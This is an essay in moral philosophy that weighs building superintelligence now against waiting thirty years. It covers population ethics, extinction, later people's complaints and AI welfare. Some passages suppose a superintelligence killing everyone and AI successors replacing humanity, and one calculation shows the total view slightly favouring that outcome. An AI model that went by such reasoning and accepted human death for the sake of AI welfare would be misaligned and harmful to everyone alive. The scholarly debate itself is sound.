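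The trustee's position is stronger in one respect. Ada might waive her rights if she is glad to be alive, just as a client can drop a case, but she cannot waive an impersonal reason because it does not belong to her.

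## When no one is born: human extinction

Parfit opens his last paper by imagining that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when the last of us dies, human history ends. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether we would have acted wrongly.

Two groups would deny that it would be worse if no more people were born. Pessimists think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict one on a child. Parfit finds this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but he thinks our successors could prevent most suffering. Optimists think most lives are worth living, but they also accept the person-affecting restriction, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If no one is born, there is nobody for whom the outcome is worse. Parfit thinks these optimists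 are deeply, though not obviously, mistaken because of what people could achieve over the next million or billion years.

Superintelligence offers a similar benefit, since existing people get about 1,400 years of life each in Bostrom's first model if the launch succeeds. But a cure for ageing need not make anyone infertile. In Parfit's case, humanity ends after everyone has agreed to the choice and lived to a very old age, whereas a failed Build Now would kill 8 billion people, many of whom never agreed to the risk. Because no one is killed in Parfit's case, we can use it to judge the loss of later people by itself.

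His verdict depends on how long history would otherwise last. Eight billion people who live for a thousand years have 8 trillion years of life in total. The 10 billion later people of the running example, at eighty years each, would have a tenth of that. Parfit also thinks it is better for one person to live to eighty than for two people to live to forty, so he does not always prefer more people to longer lives. But a population of 10 billion that lasted a million years would have 1,250 times as many years of life as the 8 billion who chose to live for a thousand years.

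### Nobody to complain

If Build Now leads to extinction, Ada is never born. Nobody is worse off for never being born, and no later person is in a bad condition. The threshold view gives no grounds for complaint either, wherever we set the minimum, because no later life falls below it. Appealing to rights does not help, since the rights Ada would have if she were born give nobody a reason to create her.

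Extinction, the worst outcome for humanity, would produce no complaints from later people, while a comfortable future without self-government might produce 10 billion. This is not absurd in itself, because existing people can complain about being killed. But a campaigner would find it harder to defend the claim that extinction would wrong our great-grandchildren than the claim that a bad future would.

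### The asymmetry

Many people think we must not have a child who would suffer terribly, but need not have one who would be happy. McMahan named this pair of beliefs the *Asymmetry* in 1981. More exactly, it is the view that we have a strong reason not to create a life that would be worse than nothing, but at most a weak reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

Narveson defended the Asymmetry by arguing that if we create a miserable child, someone will have a justified complaint, whereas if we don't create a happy child, no one will. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child has a reason to be grateful, and Narveson has not explained why the complaint should count when the gratitude does not.

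Parfit argues that a happy life can be good for the person born into it, which supports Sprigge. He allows at most that our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

Nils Holtug raises a different problem. Suppose the last people on Earth can either repopulate it or let humanity die out, and will be equally happy either way. If they have children, billions of their descendants will be happy and a few will be miserable. On a strict version of the Asymmetry, the misery counts against having children but the happiness doesn't count in favor of it, so they should let humanity end.

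In the running example, Wait is better than Build Now on the strict version, because only Build Now carries a risk of misery. But on the same version, certain extinction would be just as good for later people as Wait. And since some people would in reality be miserable even in a flourishing world, extinction would then be better. Holtug avoids this with a weaker asymmetry, on which suffering counts for more than happiness but enough happiness can outweigh it. If suffering counted ten times as much, the later lives under Build Now would still have an expected value of 576 billion units, and extinction would be a great loss.

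Pummer keeps more of the Asymmetry. He thinks the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a *permitting* reason, which can make creating the life acceptable but never obligatory. The last people on Earth may therefore have children but don't have to, and on his view the government has no duty to ensure that happy later people exist.

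Pummer also uses this view to solve the non-identity problem, because it can require us to create people who would suffer less instead of others who would suffer more. It is unclear whether this helps with Ada. If she is at 40 rather than 80 because she lacks self-government and other good things, she may suffer no more than someone at 80.

### Amy and Bobby

*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, by Thornley, argues against the second half of the Asymmetry. He defines a person-affecting view as one on which we are permitted but not required to create people with good lives, other things being equal.

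Thornley first applies such views to a case where we must create either Amy, with a life barely worth living at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. *Narrow* views, such as Boonin's and Heyd's, allow us to create Amy, while *wide* views require us to create Bobby. He then adds the option of creating both at level 10.

| Option | Amy's level | Bobby's level |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
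| Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A narrow view has to say one of three things about this choice, and Thornley finds each implausible:

- We may still create Amy alone. But then we may leave her at 1 when she could have been at 10, and the only other effect would have been another good life.
- We may create both. But then we may reduce Bobby's level from 100 to 10 just to add Amy's mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this.
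- We may create only Bobby. But then creating Amy alone was permissible until we gained the option of creating both, which is itself wrong to choose.

Thornley compares the last answer to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was offered apple or blueberry pie and ordered apple. When the waiter said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

A defender of narrow views should probably choose this last answer, because new options often change what we ought to do. In an example of Parfit's, you need not risk your life to save a stranger, but if you could save two at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. However, saving two strangers is a good choice, while creating both Amy and Bobby at level 10 is supposed to be a bad one. The defender can reply that the new option matters because it shows Amy could have been better off. Thornley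 answers that Amy gains nothing if we switch to Bobby, since she then never exists. This is a good answer to anyone who says we must switch for Amy's sake.

Wide views avoid these problems but have trouble with choices made one after another. Suppose you create Amy at 1 and, years later, decline to create Bobby at 100. Each decision seems permissible on its own, since we may create a happy person and may decline to. Yet together they have the same result as choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid. If a wide view allows the two decisions, whether you acted wrongly can depend on whether you reached that result through one choice or two. If it forbids them, whether you may decline to create Bobby can depend on whether you created Amy years ago.

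One could say that the two decisions are wrong only if you foresaw both from the start and could easily have chosen better. That fits how we judge parents, whom we blame for carelessness rather than for the exact set of children they have. But it is odd for the worth of creating a happy life to depend on what you knew at the time.

Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we must create people who would have good lives, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction. His argument shows that anyone who is neutral about creating happy lives must accept an odd verdict about Amy and Bobby, but some people will accept it. A couple who feel sure they did nothing wrong by stopping at three children may prefer that verdict to a duty to have a fourth. And a duty that applies when other things are equal does not determine how much existing people must sacrifice to fulfil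 it.

### What existing people lose

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, asks what would be wrong with human extinction if we count only objections that particular people could make. She considers four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two, because someone who never exists cannot reject a principle and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on anyone.

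This leaves a very strong objection to Build Now, which kills an expected 0.8 billion existing people. The objection to the thousand-year lives is much weaker, since everyone chooses them and nobody dies young. People could object if they found the end of human history distressing, but if they were content, then under contractualism, nothing wrong would have been done.

Samuel Scheffler doubts that we would be content if no one were born after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that humanity becomes infertile but everyone already alive lives out a normal lifespan. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do, because it depends on others who will come later. A researcher who expects a cure for cancer to take a century, for example, would have little reason to continue the work. Scheffler infers that our own lives depend more than we usually notice on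 the survival of people we will never meet.

In Parfit's case, a researcher with a thousand years to live could finish the cure herself, so she would lose less at first, but the problem would return in the last centuries. If superintelligence killed everyone overnight, nobody would have time to despair, but people would still lose the projects they had hoped others would continue. For example, a woman who has spent forty years restoring a forest wants it to be there in 2100, and extinction would leave nobody to look after it.

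Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that these will eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants may then face a conflict between what they owe to those they love and what they owe impartially. On his account, each generation can have its own reasons of attachment to want another, so these reasons can outlast the people now alive, but only if each generation continues to care.

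### The value of humanity

Someone can want humanity to survive without wanting there to be as many people as possible. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring humanity's survival. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to this value. Similarly, people who try to keep a language alive want it to have speakers, but they do not think that twice as many speakers would make it twice as valuable.

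This view explains why extinction is worse than a smaller population. If 1 billion people lived after Build Now instead of 10 billion, humanity would still survive, but on the total view, nine tenths of the value would be lost. This view also gives a reason to reject Parfit's thousand-year lives without assuming that the choice wronged anyone who was never born.

But Frick's reason barely addresses how well people must live. Humanity could survive in misery, so it has to be combined with other reasons. It is also hard to know how many existing people's lives we should risk for humanity's survival.

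In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Frick and Finneron-Burns concede too much by assuming that people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be born. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that neither philosopher's own moral theory requires this assumption.

If they are right, Ada could have a claim against extinction even though she would never exist to make it. But so could every other possible person, including the fourth child of the couple who stopped at three. We would have to say either that the couple wronged that child or that their reasons outweighed the child's claim, and the second answer seems strange when there is no child. Parfit's view is simpler because it lets us say that it would have been good for Ada to exist, and count this as a reason to prevent extinction, without saying that she has a claim to exist.

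### Dividing the difference

In the running example, the expected level of each later person is 59.4 under Build Now and 75.2 under Wait, if we count never existing as 0. We can divide the difference of 15.8 into two parts, because Wait makes later people both likelier to exist and better off if they do:

- Greater chance of existing: (0.98 − 0.90) × 76.7 = 6.1
- Better lives: 0.90 × (76.7 − 66) = 9.7

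Here 76.7 is the average level of later people under Wait if humanity survives, and 66 is the average under Build Now. If we valued the extra chance of existing at 66 instead, the two parts would be 5.3 and 10.5. How much of the difference someone accepts depends on their view of happy lives.

| View | Advantage of Wait per later person |
|---|---|
| Creating happy people is good | 15.8 |
| Creating happy people is neutral, but better lives are preferable if people will exist | 9.7 |
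| Only lives below 0 count | 0.2 |

Someone who places no value on creating happy people therefore keeps only the second part, as long as they think it matters which people we create. On a narrow view that also includes the Asymmetry, only the 0.2 from the 1% chance of misery remains.

With 10 billion later people, better lives account for more than half of the difference. Survival could account for most of it if history went on for much longer. Suppose that, if humanity survived, the first 10 billion would be followed by another 90 billion people, all at level 80 because people had regained control of the machines. The part due to survival would then rise from about 61 billion units to about 637 billion, while the part due to better lives would stay at 97 billion. This is why people who value happy lives and expect a very long future worry about extinction more than about almost anything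 else. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the weight we should give to extinction risk may depend on how good humanity's survival would be, not just on whether it would be good.

### If AI systems outlive us

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence might still exist after killing everyone. If the remaining AI systems had lives that could go well or badly for them, the future would still contain welfare. Some opponents of delay therefore argue that an AI catastrophe would not destroy most of the future's value, because AI systems could go on to build their own civilisation.

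On the total view, this could change which option is better. If extinction under either option left behind 10 billion AI systems, each living at 76.7, they would exactly replace the lost human lives, so the 6.1 would disappear and the 9.7 would remain. If there were instead 25 billion of them at level 80, their lives would total 2,000 billion units. Build Now would then have an expected total of 794 billion and Wait 792 billion, so the total view would slightly favour Build Now, despite its five times higher risk of human extinction.

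These figures apply only if the systems have welfare, and nobody knows whether they do. If they felt nothing, they would not make up for any of the lost human welfare, and if they suffered, extinction would be even worse. The figures also depend on the assumption that AI systems with good lives would exist only if humans died out. If they could live alongside us, a world with both would be better on the total view.

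The replacement is harder to accept on other views. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people has no reason to treat creating happy machines differently. Finneron-Burns can say that the welfare of AI systems does nothing for the people they killed. For Frick, much depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement. AI systems cannot continue humanity if the word means our biological species. Perhaps they could if it means a community of thinking beings who share a culture and a history, although successors who had killed the rest of the community would have a poor claim to belong to it.

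### Hendrycks's criticism

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this kind of reasoning is dangerous because people who build AI believe it. He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing and give no special weight to our own species. If AI systems could turn energy into happiness far more efficiently than we do, he argues, the theory would require us to give them all our resources, even if we died out.

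Hendrycks discusses "Sharing the World with Digital Minds," a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. The paper considers a compromise in which AI systems with a great capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks says the compromise leaves humans in "a terrarium" and shows which side utilitarians would choose if they had to. He also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

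The people he criticises have a better case than this suggests. They start from the belief that suffering matters no matter who suffers, which most of us accept for animals. If torturing a conscious machine would be wrong, it is hard to see why its happiness should count for nothing. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is also meant to protect humans. Even 0.01% of a galaxy's resources would be vastly more than humanity uses today. Many people sympathetic to utilitarianism work to prevent human extinction, partly because they doubt that the AI systems left behind would be happy.

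Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction. His more convincing argument is about risk. If the public voted to keep AI systems under human control, someone who thought this would prevent trillions of happy digital lives might be tempted to release the systems anyway, despite some chance that humans would die out. This worry is reasonable, because in the example with 25 billion AI systems, an extra 8 percentage points of extinction risk is worth taking on the total view for very little in return. But Hendrycks supports his claim about AI companies mainly with Critch's estimate and staff members' ties to the effective altruism movement, and neither shows what those people would do if they faced the choice.

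He recommends a theory called Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. It explains why parents may put their own children first, and it would not require us to make way for strangers who happened to be happier. It is less helpful to a campaigner who speaks for the distant future, because we have few connections with people who will live in 2500, and an AI system that had worked beside us for years might be more closely connected to us than they are.

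## Weighing the objection against what existing people gain

If a surgeon cancels a patient's operation in order to treat a car crash victim, the patient has a fair objection to waiting, but the surgeon is still right to cancel. The objection to Build Now on later people's behalf could likewise be fair but outweighed. It gives the government a reason to choose Wait, but existing people would also lose something under Wait.

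Suppose Build Now is worth 5 units more than Wait, on average, to each of the 8 billion existing people, after allowing for the risk that it kills them. One unit is again one level for one person, so the total gain is 40 billion units.

The 5 is an assumption, but a rough calculation shows how a gain of that size could arise. It assumes that people who die of ordinary causes have lives at level 35, and that people killed by a failed launch have lives at 20 because the launch cuts them short. Everyone else ends up at one of the example's levels for later people. Existing people then average about 61 under Build Now. If half of them died during the thirty years of Wait, they would average about 55. If only a third died, they would average about 62, and Build Now would be worth nothing to them. In Bostrom's model, Build Now gives the average existing person centuries of extra life. Someone who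 valued each of those years as highly as a year of life today would put the gain much higher than 5, but would then have to count the same centuries for later people.

### How much later people must count

Let *w* be the weight of a unit of later people's welfare compared with a unit of existing people's. In expectation, Wait is better for later people by 158 billion units if lives never lived count as a loss, and by 97 billion if they do not. Wait is therefore the better choice overall when

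- *w* × 158 > 40, that is, when *w* is above about 0.25, if lives never lived count as a loss;
- *w* × 97 > 40, that is, when *w* is above about 0.41, if they do not.

Someone who prefers Build Now on these figures must think a unit for an existing person matters about four times as much as a unit for a later person, or nearly two and a half times as much on the second count. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the gain.

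| Average gain to each existing person | Weight needed if lives never lived count as a loss | Weight needed if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.65 |

If existing people's gain doubles, later people must count for twice as much to make Wait better. Once the gain passes about 20 units on the first count, or 12 on the second, Build Now is better even if later people count fully. Someone who thinks that only lives below 0 matter can set only 2 billion units against the 40 billion, and would have to multiply them by more than 20 to prefer Wait.

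### Why the weight might be less than one

On the No-Difference View the weight is 1, so Wait is clearly better unless existing people gain a great deal. On the Two-Tier View the weight is lower, because impersonal reasons are weaker than complaints. Someone who dies waiting for a cure can complain that Wait made her worse off, but most of what later people stand to lose under Build Now gives nobody such a complaint. People in misery are an exception, but giving their 2 billion units full weight lowers the weight needed for the rest only from 0.25 to 0.24.

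Parfit's two medical programmes can help measure how much weight someone gives to impersonal reasons. Pregnancy Testing would prevent 1,000 cases of a disability a year. Suppose Preconception Testing, which leads women to have different children, would prevent more cases of the same disability. Someone who would switch to Preconception Testing once it prevented 1,200 cases gives impersonal reasons a weight of about 0.83. Someone with a weight of 0.25 would switch only at 4,000. That is a steep discount for the same disability, and many people who feel that complaints matter more would probably choose a much smaller one.

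A government might also favour existing people because it owes more to its own citizens than to strangers. The non-identity problem doesn't support this discount, because the discount would apply equally to distant people who were going to exist anyway.

### Whether great stakes create a duty

The calculation shows which option is better, but the government may not have a duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the government usually would have that duty when the far future is at stake. They think that if enough value depends on a choice, rights and self-interest matter little by comparison, and we ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the *Stakes Principle* and argues that it is false.

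He begins with a case of Scanlon's. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers there are. The value of the broadcast grows without limit as viewers are added, so a large amount of value does not create a duty by itself.

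Mogensen's main argument uses non-identity. In his example, Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, which some philosophers dispute. He thinks it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but doubts that she has a duty to. His case does not depend on small pleasures, or on the small chance that any one future person will benefit. He thinks it would be absurd to save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a population when the vaccine would save billions.

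If waiting meant having no child at all, Hiroko could permissibly have the blind child. If her only options were a sighted child and no child, she could permissibly have none. It would be surprising if she were still not permitted to choose the blind child over the sighted one, and Mogensen finds no good explanation for why this would be so. The sacrifice of staying childless cannot explain it, because we can suppose that Hiroko would be equally content without children.

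He then argues that higher stakes would not change the verdict. If Hiroko faced the same choice repeatedly, she could permissibly conceive without delay each time, so she could permissibly plan to do so every time. With enough repetitions, the plan to wait would be better by any amount, but she would still have no duty to adopt it.

Mogensen explains this with the *Non-Requiring View*. Like Pummer, he thinks happiness can justify creating a life but never require it, while suffering can require us not to create one. On this view, the better lives under Wait could justify what existing people would lose, but the government would have no duty to choose Wait for the sake of those lives, even if they were better by trillions of units. Only the risk that later people would be miserable could require the government to wait for their sake. The argument concerns how well future people live, so it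 does not address extinction.

Ada's case fits Mogensen's argument well. He expects most future people to be healthier and richer than we are, and it is hard to believe that we have a duty to replace them with people who are even better off. Few would say that a woman must delay conception to have a child with better-than-normal senses.

But the step from one choice to many is doubtful. You may turn down one request from a charity, and then another, but it does not follow that you may turn down every request for the rest of your life. Hiroko is also deciding about her own body and family, and we generally leave people free to make such decisions badly. A government deciding how 10 billion strangers will live cannot claim the same freedom. Mogensen presents the view as plausible enough to deserve further scrutiny. But he does show that the size of the 158 billion does not prove a duty, so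 anyone who says the government *must* wait needs a further argument.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualists would object to adding up gains and losses across people, because nobody experiences a gain of 40 billion units or a loss of 158 billion. They compare the complaints that individuals could make. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people can complain just as we can. She argues that most of their complaints would still be too weak to decide what we should do.

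Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates this with a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation the research saves 50 lives, but it lowers each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million, whereas each patient will die without the treatment. If Arthur compares these individual complaints one by one, he must pay for the treatment.

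Arthur has judged each complaint by the person's prospects before the event, or *ex ante*. He could instead consider the complaints people would have after it, or *ex post*. If the citizens faced separate risks, about 50 of them would die without the research, and their complaints would be as serious as the patients'. An AI catastrophe, however, kills everyone or nobody, so Arthur can be almost certain that nobody will die because he chose the patients. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint heavily, because the research changes the chance of death so little, and the patients' complaints are again stronger.

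Some philosophers allow us to add up people's complaints and weigh them against a complaint of similar seriousness, such as those of ten people facing paralysis against that of one person facing death. Curran doubts that this helps, because a tiny risk of death is not similar enough to a near-certain one. For example, if a child is choking across the road, a passer-by must help even at a very small risk of being hit by a car.

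The same reasoning has an awkward result for present-day policy. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that a volcano will kill all 10 million people in a city, and an expensive project would remove the danger. Compared one at a time, each resident's complaint is weaker than that of a single patient who needs the money for treatment, even though the project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, but replies that a government can justify a whole programme of such projects because over the years it can expect to save somebody. She doubts that this defence covers the far future, where each project changes the odds so little that it would take an impractical number of them to expect to save anyone.

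That doubt applies to a single donor or engineer, who might change the risk from superintelligence by a millionth, but not to the running example, in which thirty years of safety work cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%. In that example, later people's complaints are substantial, if they have any.

If complaints are judged before the event, a dying seventy-year-old has the strongest one, against Wait, so the contractualist chooses Build Now. On the same assumptions about existing people's lives as before, the seventy-year-old can expect a life at level 35 under Wait and about 63 under Build Now, a difference of 28. A healthy twenty-year-old would expect to be about 14 levels worse off under Build Now, and someone who will live in 2100 about 11 levels worse off.

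If we judge the choice after the event, the answer depends on whether we discount. The table compares each person with someone in the same position who ends up at level 80, then multiplies the gap between them by how much the choice changes the chance of that gap.

| Complaint | Against | Gap in levels | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventy-year-old who dies without a cure | Wait | 45 | 27 |
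| Twenty-year-old killed by the launch | Build Now | 60 | 5 |
| Later person without self-government, at 40 | Build Now | 40 | 8 |
| Later person in misery | Build Now | 100 | 1 |

Without the discount, the person in misery has the strongest complaint and the government should wait, but with the discount the seventy-year-old's complaint is strongest. Some discount seems necessary. Curran gives the example of a new flight path that would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If his possible death counted in full, no amount of convenience could justify the route.

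The seventy-year-old's victory is also hard to accept because she would win even if she were the only such patient in the world and 10 billion later people each stood to lose 11 levels. A philosopher can avoid this result by holding that 11 is close enough to 28 for the smaller losses to be added together, but then the number of people on each side matters again, and later people could easily outnumber the dying.

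### Complaints under Wait

If a high minimum or a right to self-government gives Ada a complaint, it also gives one to the different people who would live at level 40 if Wait turned out badly. A campaigner who cites the 3.0 billion expected complaints under Build Now should therefore compare them with the 0.8 billion under Wait, not with zero.

Pummer goes further. He thinks even someone with a good life has a partial complaint about the suffering in it. Suppose we can create a girl with sixty happy years and six months of suffering, a boy with sixty happy years and one month of suffering, or nobody. Either child would have a partial complaint, but on Pummer's view we may create the boy, because his happiness justifies his month of suffering. It would be wrong to create the girl, because she would be no happier than the boy, so nothing would justify her extra five months of suffering. Choosing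 Wait can therefore be right even though people born under it could complain.

Ada may suffer no more than someone at level 80, but Pummer has an answer for cases like hers. He thinks a person's happiness can partly *silence*, or weaken, the reason against creating them. If two people would each suffer for six months, but one would have sixty happy years and the other forty, the extra twenty years silence much of the reason against creating the happier person, so it is wrong to create the other instead.

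The answer works but gives Wait only limited support. If neither person suffered at all, Pummer would allow us to create either, but adding the same six months of suffering to both lives makes it wrong to create the less happy one. The reason to prefer the happier person also cannot be stronger than the reason against the other's suffering. So however far Ada's life falls short of 80, the case for Wait can be no stronger than the reason against the ordinary pain and grief in lives like hers. Existing people might lose decades by waiting, and Pummer leaves open how to weigh their claims against such reasons.

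One person's happiness also cannot remove another's complaint about suffering. Pummer imagines two buttons. One creates a person who suffers for six months and has no happiness. The other creates a hundred people with a hundred happy years each, and someone else who suffers for three years. He thinks we may press the second button but do not have to. Similarly, everyone else's happiness might make it permissible to bring about a flourishing world that includes a few miserable people, but those people would still have a complaint.

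### Mistakes in the weighing

Campaigners can exaggerate the case against Build Now by comparing it with certain flourishing, which the government cannot choose. Certain flourishing would be worth 800 billion units to later people, 206 billion more than Build Now, so using it as the alternative would lower the weight needed from 0.25 to 0.19. Bostrom points out that doing without superintelligence is not a "risk-free baseline" either, because people would keep dying of disease and other powerful technologies may threaten everyone. Supporters of Build Now make the same mistake as the campaigners when they compare today's deaths with a successful launch.

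It is also easy to count one loss twice. The 40 billion units already account for the risk that Build Now kills existing people, so nobody should subtract those deaths again. Ada's lack of self-government is a harder case. Suppose that for both Build Now and Wait, a campaigner adds 10 units, at full weight, for every person whose right to self-government the option violates. The difference between the two totals is 22 billion units, which lowers the weight needed on the second count from 0.41 to 0.19. This is legitimate if the 10 units represent the wrong done to these people. But if they represent how much worse life is without self-government, the campaigner has counted that loss twice, because it is already part of why Ada is at 40.

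An act that gives nobody a complaint may still be wrong. Even Pummer, who bases every reason on some individual's point of view, thinks it can be wrong to create a person who has no complaint overall. Mogensen's permission covers only the choice between different good lives, and he grants that one choice is better. A government that relied on this permission would still have to justify the 1% chance of misery and explain to a healthy twenty-year-old why it had accepted a 10% chance of killing her.
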